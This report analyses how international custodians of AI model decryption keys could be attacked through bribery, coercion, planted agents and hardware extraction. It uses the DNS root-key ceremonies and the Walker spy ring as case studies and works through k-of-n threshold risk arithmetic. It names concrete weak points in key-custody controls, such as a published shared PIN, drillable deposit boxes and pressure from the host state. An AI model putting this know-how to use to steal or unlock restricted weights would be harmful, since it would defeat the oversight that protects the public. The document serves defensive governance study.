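# Coercion, bribery and insider compromise of international custodians of AI model keys

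## What an international key custodian would hold and how its people could be attacked

An international custodian of AI model keys is a proposed institution that would keep a powerful AI model encrypted until several governments agreed to its use. The custodian, either a new treaty body or a group of states acting together, would hold the decryption key. Several writers on AI governance have proposed versions of the idea since 2024, mostly to stop one country or company from taking a model that the others had agreed to restrict.

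Anyone who holds such a key becomes worth bribing, recruiting or kidnapping. No such custodian exists yet, so there is no record of how its staff would cope. The evidence has to come from people who have guarded comparable things, such as the internet's root key, bank vaults, nuclear weapons, cryptocurrency, treaty secrets and the AI models that companies hold today.

### Weights, keys and shares

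A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights. *Beyond the binary*, a paper from the European think tank CFG, defines them as the parameters that determine how a model behaves. A modern system has hundreds of billions to trillions of them (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026). Copying the finished file costs almost nothing. Anyone who has the file and enough suitable chips can run the model without the developer's permission.

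Encryption scrambles the file so that only someone with the right key can restore it. The key is a number short enough to fit on one line of text. A treaty model key decrypts a model restricted by an international agreement, or authorises its use. If one person held the key, an attacker would only have to coerce or bribe that person. The usual remedy is to split the key into shares that are useless until enough of them are combined.

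The cryptographer Adi Shamir devised the standard method for splitting a key in 1979. If the key is 7, for example, the designer can draw a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7 and rises by 3 at each step. Its heights at steps one, two and three are 10, 13 and 16, and three people each receive one height. Any two people can redraw the line and find the 7, but one person alone cannot, because a line through a single point may cross the axis anywhere. To require six people, the designer replaces the line with a curve that takes six points to determine (a polynomial of degree five). Real systems also do the arithmetic modulo a large prime, so that five holders pooling their shares learn nothing about the key. *EigenAI* (2026), a design for running AI models so that outsiders can check the results, uses a scheme of this type. Each node of a network holds a different share and releases it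 only to hardware that proves which code it is running.

Under a k-of-n threshold, any k of the n holders can use the key together, but fewer cannot. The blocking group, the smallest group that can prevent the key's use, has n − k + 1 holders. With nine holders and a threshold of six, three refusals still leave six willing holders, so blocking takes four refusals.

Holders would probably keep their shares in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that store a key and use it without revealing it. A coerced holder could not disclose the share, but could still switch the device on for the attacker. The holders also don't have to reassemble the key to decrypt. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) describes a scheme in which each participating site keeps its own secret share, computes a partial decryption and sends it to an aggregator, who combines the results.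 The scheme is n-of-n, meaning that every site must take part, so any single site can block decryption. AI models pose a further difficulty, because decrypting one produces the weights themselves, whereas a statistical analysis produces only a few harmless coefficients.

### Who would hold what

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains the most concrete version of international key custody, though its author calls the note a work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong. Nine founding states (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would jointly build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. "If technically feasible", the project would encrypt the weights, give each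 founder a part, and allow decryption only if two-thirds of the founders agree. Read literally, this means each founder holds a piece of the encrypted file. Engineers would more likely encrypt the whole file and split the key, which would keep the same two-thirds threshold.

Forethought is concerned that the United States, which would have 52% of the votes and half of the data centres, might take full control of the data centres once the system existed. For the same reason, the leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If any one founder could throw a switch alone, that founder could in practice block use of the system, whatever the threshold for unlocking the weights.

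Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", propose that each AI chip carry a second processor, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, that checks what the chip is doing against a ruleset. The processor would accept a new ruleset only with the cryptographic signatures of a set of approvers, most likely major states. Anyone can check such a signature, but only the owner of a private key can produce it, so each approver would again have a key to guard.

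Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration requires every approver to sign, which prevents a majority from writing rules aimed at one state but lets any approver stall the system. Rules would expire after, say, three months, and chips without fresh rules would lock down, so they suggest letting a majority of approvers extend the old rules when talks fail. They also consider a k-of-n vote, but they put the votes needed to block at n − k when the correct number is n − k + 1. They also propose that cameras and resident staff from each major bloc watch production in the chip factories, and that employees undergo background checks for links to national intelligence agencies.

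*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a scheme in which no person would need to hold the key. Developers would encrypt the weights so that only certain chips could decrypt them, which would let the other parties to an agreement know where every working copy was. The human targets would then be the engineers who design and make those chips and the officials who decide which chips qualify. Scher and Thiergart caution that these chips may not be secure enough.

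*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", the proposal closest to an ordinary key custodian. Chips would encrypt a model's weights during training, and researchers could still test the model. A central or multilateral body would issue the decryption key for any release, possibly with several parties authorising it jointly. The scheme would not stop misuse by the developer's own staff after training. Some treaty drafts go further and give the international body the model files themselves. Under If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, a state would hand over saved versions of a model in training, including the final one, whenever the treaty's monitoring agency asked. The agency's staff would then be guarding usable weights, and access would not require approval from several people unless the agency added that rule.

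As of late November 2026 no government or international body is publicly known to hold such a key, and none of the agreements described here, as reported, gives an outside holder custody of weights or keys. In July, 29 countries, including China, Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, founded a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) describes as a body for cooperation and governance. In September, American companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that adds outside auditors but, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, leaves the controls inside the companies. In mid-November the United States and nine partners promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) also reports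 that a planned channel for the United States and China to warn each other of serious AI incidents was not yet operating. When Trump and Xi met that week, they agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

### Getting in without the key

Even if a custodian's staff could not be corrupted, attackers might still steal the weights from the chips that run the model, because a chip has to work on them in readable form. Chipmakers now sell processors that decrypt data only inside a protected area called an enclave, and *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) names Nvidia's H100 as the first graphics processor with the feature. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by well-resourced states. *AI Security Priorities* proposes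 a "secure weight module" for settings where today's enclaves fall short, but says secure hardware is not a complete solution.

The number of chips an attacker must compromise depends on the attacker's goal. Secretly training a new model in breach of the rules would take a great many, but extracting an existing one "may only require compromising one device", Aarne and Petrie write. They suggest testing a random one in every thousand finished devices very thoroughly, and calculate that this would give a 63% chance of discovering a batch of 1,000 doctored chips at the factory. By the same formula, a single doctored chip has a 0.1% chance of being discovered. Other layers would help, such as assigning chips to buyers at random so that the attacker could not predict where the doctored one went. Factory testing would not catch an owner who opens a chip after delivery. For that case, *Flexible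 Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) relies on the enclosure, which would wipe the chip's secret keys when it detected tampering.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements meant to hold off the strongest state attackers, confines readable weights to isolated networks, each inside a single physical facility, and caps how much data can flow out. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media. Attackers would therefore have reason to target the administrators of those facilities and the people who carry the media, neither of whom would appear on a list of key holders.

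### Six pressures and three aims

An insider is a person with authorised access who misuses it, whether willingly, for money or under threat. Attackers could use several methods to create an insider or to succeed without one.

- Kidnapping is fast and loud. The captors seize a holder and demand a share, a PIN or a fingerprint, but the holder soon fails to turn up somewhere, so they have to finish before colleagues notice.
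- Threats against a holder's family leave the holder free to go to work. The badge and the face are genuine and pass every identity check.
- Bribery needs a holder who will take the money, perhaps because of debts or a grievance. It can leave a financial trail, which is one reason employers with secrets to protect check their employees' finances.
- Recruitment by an intelligence service may also involve money, but it can draw on loyalty, resentment or blackmail, and an officer may cultivate one person for years before asking for anything.
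- Placing an agent on the staff avoids the need to turn anyone. The background checks that Aarne and Petrie propose are aimed at this. An international body would have a particular problem here, since it would depend on member states for records about their own citizens, and the state that sent the agent could also supply the clean file.
- Spying on the facility requires no disloyalty at all. A hidden camera or a doctored device can capture a PIN. It can also reveal shift patterns and home addresses, which makes kidnapping and family threats easier.

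The first two are coercion, which means forcing people to act by threatening them, their family or their livelihood. Coercion can defeat safeguards that rely on trustworthy people, because even an honest and carefully chosen holder may give way when their child is in danger.

An attacker may use these methods to copy the weights, to run the model without permission while leaving it in place, or to stop others from using it when they are entitled to.

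Copying does the most lasting damage, because all the protection has to work before the copy leaves. The owner of a stolen door key can change the lock, and other parties can in principle stop accepting a stolen signing key. But once a thief has decrypted and copied a file, a new key protects only the custodian's copy. The same holds if the thief copied only the encrypted file, perhaps years earlier, and obtains the old key later, because re-encrypting the original doesn't change the stolen version.

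After a theft, the remaining defence is to deny the thief the machines needed to run the model. A large model needs many advanced chips, so an agreement that tracks chips might make a stolen copy harder to use. Scher and Thiergart think this would probably fail for a model small enough to run on consumer hardware, because no authority could control all such hardware.

Unauthorised use of a model is easier to recover from than theft of its weights. Suppose an attacker coerces enough key holders to approve a session, runs the model inside its protected facility for a night, and loses access in the morning. The weights are still in the facility, and the custodian can replace the key holders and change its procedures. But the attacker keeps whatever the model produced that night, such as a method for breaking into a power grid.

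An attacker can block use of a model without gaining access to it. A state might want to deny its rivals a model during a crisis, or a criminal might hold the system to ransom. If decryption requires six of nine key shares, the attacker needs four holders to refuse, disappear or die. The block ends if one of them returns. If four shares are destroyed, the remaining five cannot decrypt the model, and it is lost unless someone kept another copy of the weights or a backup of the key, which could itself be stolen. A holder can also be the attacker. Aarne and Petrie describe an approver state that has secretly found a way round the rules on its own chips and then refuses to sign updates, so that everyone else's chips shut down.

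### The arithmetic of six of nine

If an attacker compromises each of n holders independently with probability p, the chance that at least m of them are compromised is the sum, for every j from m to n, of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n. There are 84 ways to choose six people from nine. At p = 5%, a rate of dishonesty that the designers of the internet's root-key system assumed, the chance that exactly six of nine holders are compromised is 84 × 0.05⁶ × 0.95³, or about 1.1 in a million. Adding the cases of seven, eight and nine brings the chance of compromising enough holders to open to about 1.2 in a million. The chance that at least four are compromised, which is enough to block, is about 6.4 in 10,000, more than 500 times as high.

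At p = 20%, the chance of opening rises to about 3 in 1,000. The risk to each person has risen fourfold, but the risk to the model has risen roughly 2,700-fold, because the threshold works by multiplying small probabilities together and protects less as they grow. The same calculation for other rules shows the tradeoff a designer would face.

| Rule | Opening takes | Blocking takes | Opened, p = 5% | Blocked, p = 5% | Opened, p = 20% | Blocked, p = 20% |
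|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 5 holders | 5 holders | 3.3 in 100,000 | 3.3 in 100,000 | 2% | 2% |
| 6 of 9 | 6 holders | 4 holders | 1.2 in a million | 6.4 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 8.6% |
| 9 of 9 | 9 holders | 1 holder | 2 in a trillion | 37% | 5 in 10 million | 87% |

If all nine key holders must agree, stealing the model through them is almost impossible, but anyone who compromises one holder can shut the model down. Because a stolen model cannot be recovered and a blocked one usually can, requiring more than a bare majority looks sensible for weights, though less so for a model that people need in an emergency.

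The figures understate the custodian's risk in at least two ways. They use the same p for opening and blocking, although a holder who is merely ill, under arrest or stranded without a visa adds to a block but not to a theft. They also don't account for time. If 5% is the risk in a single year and stolen shares stay valid, the risk to each holder over five years is about 23%, which is worse than the 20% columns. The holders can counter this by periodically splitting the same key afresh, so that shares from different rounds can't be combined and the attacker has to collect six within one round.

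Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Five of Forethought's nine founding countries are the Five Eyes, chosen partly because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. A single penetration of the systems they share could compromise several holders at once, a common-cause compromise that the multiplication above leaves out. Opening the model takes six holders and blocking it takes four, so all five together could block it but would need one more holder to open it.

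## The internet's root key: custody shared among volunteers from many countries

The closest existing counterpart to a treaty model key is the key at the top of the internet's naming system. Volunteers from around the world have helped guard it since 2010 in ceremonies that anyone can watch online. Its operator says that even if 5% of the people it trusts were dishonest, the chance of finding a group able to misuse the key would be below one in a million, a claim that outsiders can check.

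### What the key signs

The domain name system (DNS) turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. The root zone, the file at the top of the system, directs computers to the servers for endings such as .org and .jp. The original design gave computers no way to check that an answer was genuine. Engineers later added DNSSEC, a system in which digital signatures at each level confirm the keys of the level below. No level above the root can confirm the root's own key, so resolvers (the machines that look up names for users) carry a copy of its public key and trust it outright.

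ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California that coordinates internet names and addresses, controls the private half of the root key, known as the key signing key. According to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), this key signs only other keys, while the American company Verisign holds a separate zone signing key that signs the root's other records. An ICANN affiliate does the daily work under the older name IANA, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority. The US government had a formal role in the operation until October 2016.

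Nobody who helps guard ICANN's key may help guard Verisign's. Even so, a thief with ICANN's key could use it to sign their own zone key, without needing Verisign's. The thief would then have to send victims forged answers, usually by intercepting their traffic, because the real root servers would still give real answers.

### A signing ceremony

IANA uses the key at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Each site has its own seven Crypto Officers, volunteers from the internet's technical community who cannot be affiliated with ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign. About four times a year, staff and officers meet at one of the sites to sign Verisign's keys for the coming quarter. The current rules, IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), require at least seven people in four different roles for this, and nobody may hold two roles.

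1. A Ceremony Administrator and an Internal Witness, both from the operator's side, open the safe room together.
2. Two Safe Security Controllers open one safe each. The first safe contains the hardware security modules and the second contains a set of deposit boxes. Two people can open each safe, in case one is absent.
3. At least three of the seven officers unlock their own deposit boxes with metal keys they have brought from home. Inside are the credentials that activate a module, in tamper-evident bags.
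4. The officers' credentials go into the module one at a time, and the third activates it. The computer that controls the module has no network connection.
5. Staff bring in Verisign's request on removable media, after confirming its digital fingerprint with Verisign by telephone or another separate channel. The module signs one set of keys for each ten-day slot of the quarter. Each signature lasts 21 days, so that neighbouring slots overlap.
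6. Three officers must stay for as long as the module is active. Afterwards everything goes back into the boxes and safes.

Each officer holds a metal key to a box containing a credential that helps switch on a device. The officers never hold the root key or a share of it.

The August 2026 ceremony in El Segundo was broadcast live, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) also provides footage from three audit cameras, the annotated script, the logs and the signing computer's operating system. An engineer in any country can check which software ran and whether participants followed the script, but the footage cannot show whether someone threatened an officer's family the week before.

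If the modules at both sites failed, the operator would have to restore the key from encrypted backups. The key that unlocks the backups is split into seven shares, any five of which can rebuild it. Seven other volunteers, the Recovery Key Share Holders, keep these shares in sealed bags at places of their choosing. The backups stay in the two facilities, where access requires an administrator, a witness and a safe controller, so a thief who collected five shares abroad would still need to get hold of a backup.

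New keys travel between the sites before they go into service. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires trusted staff to carry them. If anyone loses track of a package, the operator must treat the key inside as compromised and never use it. When the shares that unlock a package also travel, they are split among several couriers so that no single courier can combine them.

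The thresholds have not changed since IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020), but the equipment has. In March 2024 Foley (2024), IANA's key manager, announced a new edition of the rules to cover security modules from another manufacturer. The operator previously required modules certified at level 4, the highest grade of the US government's standard, but now accepts level 3 and, as a temporary measure, modules still awaiting certification. Keys are copied between the new modules with a "domain key", which five of seven share holders or Crypto Officers can rebuild. The officers may therefore now take part in recovery, which the 2020 rules left to the share holders.

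### What the background checks cover

Before giving someone a trusted role, the operator confirms their previous employment and their highest or most relevant degree, contacts professional references, and checks their credit and financial records as far as the law where they live allows. The check must cover at least the previous three years and be repeated at least every five. A repeat check that meets only these minimums leaves out the first two of the five years since the last one.

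The operator may reject or remove people for false statements, very poor references or signs of financial irresponsibility. This list, the same as in 2020, does not include criminal records or contacts with foreign intelligence services, but it is a minimum and the operator may do more. The holders come from 17 countries, and how much a financial check reveals depends on national law.

The root key's operator does not undertake to ask holders about threats to themselves or their families, and its published rules for holders provide no signal for someone acting under duress. However, the personnel policy listed among IANA's *Policies and Procedures* does cover sabotage, espionage and, in extreme cases, terrorism by insiders.

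After they are appointed, holders mostly report on themselves. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* requires officers to report immediately anything that may have compromised their box key, and requires share holders to show every year that they still have the sealed card. An officer whose child is in danger may be very unlikely to make that report, and a share holder can pass the yearly check while taking orders from someone else.

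Under the rules, the volunteers are also supposed to serve limited terms, but four of the current holders have served since 2010. That is long enough for an intelligence officer to have approached them gradually.

### The one-in-a-million claim

The operator's figure comes from multiplying the chances of corruption in each role. If each person has an independent 5% chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least three of a site's seven officers are dishonest is about 0.0038. The chance that at least one of a safe's two controllers is dishonest is 1 − 0.95², or 0.0975, so the chance that this is true of both safes is 0.0975², or about 0.0095. Multiplying the results for officers and controllers gives about 36 in a million, well above the claimed limit.

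The risk then depends on the administrators and the witnesses. With one person in each role, the chance that both are dishonest is 0.05², and the total falls to about 0.09 in a million. But the operator needs substitutes, and if *a* people are available for a role, the chance that at least one is dishonest rises to 1 − 0.95^*a*. The practice statement does not give the number of people in either role, so the table below shows the results for several numbers. The last column assumes the attacker can use whichever site has the corrupt group, which roughly doubles the risk.

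| Administrators and witnesses (number of each) | Chance at a given site, per million | Chance at either site, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 11.5 |

For a single site, the claim holds with up to three people in each role and fails with four. Counting both sites, it already fails with three. It fails by small margins, and the method overstates the danger in one respect, because it treats any sufficient number of dishonest people as a conspiracy even though they would still have to find one another. The backup route adds almost no risk, since the chance that five of the seven share holders are dishonest is about six in a million, and they would also need three dishonest staff.

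Independence matters far more. The four people on the staff side answer to the same organisation under the same country's law. If a single event, such as a court order or infiltrated management, turned all four at once, only the officers would remain, and the chance of finding three corrupt ones would be 0.0038, or about 1 in 270. If the pressure also raised each officer's risk to 20%, that chance would be 15%.

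The 5% is also a rate of dishonesty, as though the operator had picked its volunteers at random from a population with a few dishonest people in it. An attacker who uses threats can choose the three volunteers who look easiest to reach, because their names are on a public list.

### Seventeen countries, one jurisdiction

IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 current holders, not counting 12 vetted substitutes, and gives a country for each.

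| Group | Countries | To act | To block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers, Virginia | Australia, Chile, Czech Republic, Sri Lanka, Sweden, United States, Zimbabwe | 3 | 5 |
| Officers, California | Brazil, Germany, Iceland, Mauritius, Philippines, Sweden, Tanzania | 3 | 5 |
| Recovery Key Share Holders | United States (2), China, Czech Republic, Denmark, New Zealand, Trinidad and Tobago | 5 | 3 |

No country has more than one officer at either site, so no government could supply the required three from its own people. The share holders are less evenly spread. The two Americans and the New Zealander come from Five Eyes countries and together could block a recovery, but rebuilding the key would require at least two holders from outside that alliance.

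The equipment's location undoes much of the benefit of spreading custody across countries. Both buildings are in the United States, along with the modules, the encrypted backups and the officers' credentials. An officer from Tanzania keeps a metal key at home, but the credential it protects never leaves El Segundo. Locksmiths can drill a deposit box, and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024) includes a procedure for when an officer's box key is unavailable. The PIN would not protect the credentials either, because IANA sets the same one for every smartcard and publishes it in its policy. Enforcing the rule that three officers must be present when anyone opens a box therefore depends on the staff and cameras.

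Four corrupt staff members willing to drill open the boxes would not need any officer. With three administrators and three witnesses, the chance of finding such a group is about 190 in a million, more than 250 times the figure in the table for the same staffing. They would have to drill on camera, and the noise and broken boxes would be hard to explain at the next ceremony.

The US government could seize the buildings or order the staff to cooperate, without relying on corrupt staff. The 2020 practice statement is governed by California law and allows the operator to hand over confidential information, including private keys, in response to a subpoena or similar legal process. Because the modules release the key only in encrypted form, a court would more likely demand a signature or the equipment than the key itself.

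The US government also controls whether officers can enter the country for ceremonies. Routine ceremonies need three officers present there, and IANA requires the volunteers to keep their passports and, where necessary, US visas valid. The government could stop normal signing without touching the key by refusing entry to five officers at each site. It could also detain officers after they landed. The main restraint is that a seizure would probably become known, and resolver operators in other countries could then stop trusting the key. This restraint is weaker against a secret order, because someone in the room would have to be willing to disclose it.

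### The safe and the pandemic

In February 2020 the lock on one of the El Segundo safes failed, with no attacker involved, and the operator had to postpone that quarter's ceremony for several days until a locksmith could open the safe. The whole system can be blocked by as few people as can block its weakest step. On paper, blocking a site takes five absent officers, but one jammed lock was enough, and the absence of both people who can open one safe would be too.

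The operator could tolerate the delay because IANA rules that year required a ceremony to take place at least 33 days before the quarter it served, and a second site was ready. A treaty model key that people used daily would not have that slack.

The pandemic then kept the officers at home. In April 2020 IANA added a clause on "variances", which allows the operator's management to depart from the normal procedures after a disaster if it documents and announces the changes. The operator may also sign keys further ahead than the usual 180-day limit if Verisign and the senior managers of both organisations agree. The officers sent their box keys ahead, and staff opened the boxes while the officers watched by video. In-person ceremonies did not return until 2022 (Wessels and Arends, 2026, *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*).

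During that time the officers could object in public, but they could no longer stop a signature by leaving the room with their keys, because the staff had everything they needed to sign. A treaty custodian would face the same choice in a war, an epidemic or a breakdown in diplomatic relations. It would need an emergency rule, and an attacker who could not corrupt six holders might try to cause an emergency instead.

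### Replacing the key

When the operator replaces the key, resolvers worldwide have to add the new one to their trusted set before it takes over. The operator generated the current key in 2024 and published its public half in January 2025. A resolver that sees the new key properly signed for 30 days can add it automatically. Wessels and Arends found that after about 500 days, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their settings had done so.

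The switch took place on 11 October 2026. At the August ceremony, staff had also prepared signatures for going back to the old key in case the switch failed. Four days after the switch, ICANN announced that it had been completed as planned, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry. ICANN had received reports that some systems were affected and was still assessing whether the switch was the cause. It plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

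ICANN postponed the first replacement of the root key from 2017 to 2018 because some resolvers seemed unready. In 2023 it generated a new key but retired it unused, because the manufacturer was about to end support for the modules holding it. Under *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (Pavez, 2026), which was published for comment, the next replacement would run from 2027 to 2030 and switch to a different signature algorithm.

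In an emergency, the operator commits to publishing an interim key within 48 hours, but resolvers would take longer to adopt it. If the operator had lost the key, it would give them at least 30 days' notice, and any that failed to update would stop working. If a thief had the key, waiting would be riskier, because the old key is used to authenticate its successor, so the thief could authenticate a false one. In 2026, seven years after ICANN revoked the first root key, about 3.5% of the reporting resolvers still held it.

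### How far a treaty model key resembles it

Someone who misuses the root key has to produce something others can see. A forged set of keys carries a valid signature from the root but doesn't match the one the operator published, so anyone who keeps a copy can prove the fraud. A careful attacker might show the forgery to only a few victims, who might not notice. But once someone does, the operator can replace the key, and the forgeries stop working on resolvers that have dropped the old one. Decrypting a model, by contrast, may leave nothing for outsiders to see, and replacing the key doesn't protect weights that have already been taken. A weights custodian could copy the ceremonies but would get little use from the 48-hour plan.

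The root key is a better guide to the signed chip rules that Aarne and Petrie propose, because people could inspect a bad ruleset. The damage would be limited to what the chips did before someone noticed.

A custodian of weights could still borrow ICANN's rule about new keys, which ICANN can discard if they go astray in transit because nothing depends on them yet. The custodian could likewise wait until every share had reached its holder before encrypting a model, and start again with a new key if a share went missing. It would do better to have holders keep their shares in their own countries, as ICANN's share holders do, than to keep every credential in the host state, as ICANN does for its officers. It would also need a higher threshold than three of seven.

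The ceremonies make kidnapping an officer impractical. Kidnappers would gain a metal key, but to use it they would have to wait for the next ceremony and send the officer through an American airport into a filmed room with at least six other people. Threatening the officer's family would be more practical, because the officer would still travel to the ceremony alone and on time. If an AI model were in constant use, its key holders might have to approve sessions every week from wherever they lived, so kidnappers would not have to wait for a ceremony.

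Publishing the holders' names lets the technical community judge whether to trust them, but it also gives attackers a list of targets. For the root key, this tradeoff is probably worthwhile because a thief's gains would be temporary. For the same reason, the record since 2010 is limited evidence that the arrangement is secure. No theft or misuse of the key is publicly known, but the volunteers have probably never faced an attacker who badly needed it. There are easier ways to redirect someone's internet traffic, such as breaking into the account that controls a single domain name.

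## The Walker spy ring and how intelligence agencies vet the people who hold secrets

In the late 1960s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, set up a department to recruit foreigners who handled cipher keys. About twenty of its people worked full time on North Americans, according to a history of the National Security Agency (NSA) that the National Archives has released. The department's best American source, John Walker, had already volunteered. Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling the Navy's keys in October 1967, and he and the people he recruited spied until the FBI arrested him in May 1985.

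### What Walker could reach

Navy ships and bases scrambled their radio messages with cipher machines. The settings changed regularly, and operators took them from printed key lists. Anyone with the same machine and list could read the messages.

Walker had joined the Navy in 1955 and held a top-secret clearance for cryptographic material. USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014) recounts that his performance reports were excellent and that he had passed the psychological screening for sailors who work near nuclear weapons. He ran the radio room of a missile submarine and later worked at a submarine headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *On This Date in History Calendar* (2024) describes his Norfolk job as "crypto custodian", someone who looks after the keys.

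Walker was also short of money. He had put his savings into land in South Carolina and opened a bar there, but it did badly and he had to drive a taxi as well. In October 1967 he photocopied a list of the next month's settings for one machine, drove to the Soviet embassy in Washington and asked for someone in security. The KGB's station chief, Boris Solomatin, suspected a trap, since the FBI watched the building. But the document's format matched papers that another spy had supplied, and Walker spoke only about money, whereas impostors usually professed a love of communism. Solomatin talked with him for two hours and paid him a few thousand dollars.

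Three months later North Korea captured an American spy ship, the *Pueblo*, which carried one of the Navy's main cipher machines, the KW-7. Officials knew that the Soviets had probably obtained the machine, but the armed services assumed that it was useless without the key lists, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Walker delivered a KW-7 list that month. Good ciphers are designed to stay safe even if an enemy has the machine, but their security then depends entirely on the people who hold the keys. Custodians of an encrypted AI model would be in the same position if a thief had already copied the encrypted file.

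Walker used his authority as a military courier to carry documents to his quarters, where he photographed them with a miniature camera. He left the film at hiding places near Washington, usually twice a year. After the first weeks, the KGB did not meet him in person again for a decade. It paid him about $1 million in total, or roughly $55,000 a year. Although this was a lot of money for a warrant officer, it was very little for a superpower, and a state that wanted an AI model could offer far more.

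### The friend and the relatives

Walker found spying harder when the Navy posted him to sea or to offices with stricter controls, so he retired in 1976 and had other people collect secrets for him. The first was Jerry Whitworth, a friend and fellow radioman, who was active by 1975. Whitworth later served on the supply ship *Niagara Falls* in the post Walker had once held. Walker's older brother Arthur, a retired officer who worked for a defence contractor and owed him money, supplied repair records and manuals. In 1983 Walker recruited his son Michael, a clerk on the aircraft carrier *Nimitz*, who copied more than 1,500 documents.

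Walker also tried to recruit his daughter Laura, who was in the Army, but she refused. Of the four people he is known to have asked, three agreed. At a meeting in Casablanca in 1977, Walker's KGB contact criticised him for bringing in Whitworth, and Walker promised to recruit nobody else.

The Soviets worried that each recruit could give the others away, and Walker's family had known about his spying for years. His wife Barbara found a bag of classified documents within a year of his visit to the embassy. He confessed to her and took her along to one of the hiding places. Laura knew by 1979 at the latest. Neither told the authorities until November 1984.

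### Why checks and inspections missed him

When Walker's clearance came up for renewal, he forged the paperwork instead of going through the required new investigation. Laura Heath, a US Army major who studied the case for a master's thesis, concluded that the Navy's background investigations in that period were cursory, often late and based more on hunches than on scientific criteria. Whitecaps' *Masters Thesis Analysis of Spy Case* (2005) reproduces her summary. She also found that far too many people had access to the keys, and that audits could not detect copying even in theory. An auditor counts the key lists to confirm that they are all there, and Walker left the lists in place after photographing them.

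Navy captain Esmond Smith (1997) wrote in *Ultra and the Walker Case* that the NSA's procedures for handling keys would have given adequate protection if everyone had followed them. Heath's account fits the facts better. Walker broke the rules when he forged his renewal and took documents to his room, but his job gave him legitimate access to the lists, and checking that everything was in its place could not reveal what he did while he had them. According to *The Independent*, Walker said that a chain of discount stores had better security than the Navy.

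Soviet ships kept appearing at the right time and place to watch American exercises. Rich Haver, a senior naval intelligence analyst, sometimes wondered whether the Soviets were reading Navy messages, but he had no proof. According to Smith, investigators usually blamed careless conversations or predictable supply movements. He explains that the NSA was responsible for the ciphers and may have been reluctant to suspect them, that replacing the keys and machines worldwide would have cost an enormous amount, and that there was nearly always some other explanation. German officers in the Second World War had similar reasons to trust their Enigma machine while the British were reading its messages, and the German service that investigated suspected leaks was also responsible for the ciphers.

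When the NSA learned of the KGB's new department, a committee under David Boak, who ran the agency's communications security work, concluded that keys were highly vulnerable to compromise and that the government should put every effort into protecting them. The NSA had identified the right weakness years before it knew Walker's name, but knowing that someone was probably selling keys was not enough to find him.

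### How the FBI learned of him

Barbara Walker, by then divorced, called the FBI's Boston office in November 1984. FBI Studies (2015) describes her as poor, drinking heavily and bitter after years of an unhappy marriage. The agent who interviewed her noted that she drank a large glass of vodka while they talked. He decided her story needed no follow-up, and his report went into a file.

A supervisor found it about a month later during a quarterly review of inactive cases and sent it to Norfolk. Agents there asked the NSA to look at Walker's Navy record, and the NSA replied that if he was a spy, the country had a big problem. The FBI opened a full investigation in March 1985 and gave Barbara and Laura polygraph tests to check their account, according to ClearanceJobs' *Codename Wind Flyer* (2022). Agents then tapped Walker's telephones. In May they followed him to a country road in Maryland,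 where he left a package of 127 classified documents from the *Nimitz*. They arrested him at his motel.

Barbara and Laura came forward because they had turned against John Walker. Relatives of a custodian acting under threat would have good reason to keep quiet, because they might be the ones threatened.

### The damage

The first official assessments were too optimistic. In June 1985 The Christian Science Monitor reported the damage as "serious but not catastrophic", and the Navy's top officer, Admiral James Watkins, said the problem was "bounded". That summer Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer who had defected, told the FBI that Walker's material had let the KGB decipher more than a million messages. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger later concluded that the ring had given the Soviet Union significant gains in naval warfare, including access to data on weapons, sensors, tactics and readiness.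 The director of naval intelligence, William Studeman, called the damage unprecedented.

Smith thinks much of the traffic had little tactical value because it was probably months old by the time the Soviets could read it. He thinks the worst harm was that the Soviet Navy learned from the messages how far behind it was and the direction of American weapons development. After the Cold War, Solomatin similarly said that Walker had helped the KGB understand how the American military thought. Officials never found out how useful the keys would have been in a war between the two navies.

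Delay would protect an AI model much less than it protects naval messages. A message about a ship's position is of little use after a few days, but a thief who obtains a model six months late can still run it.

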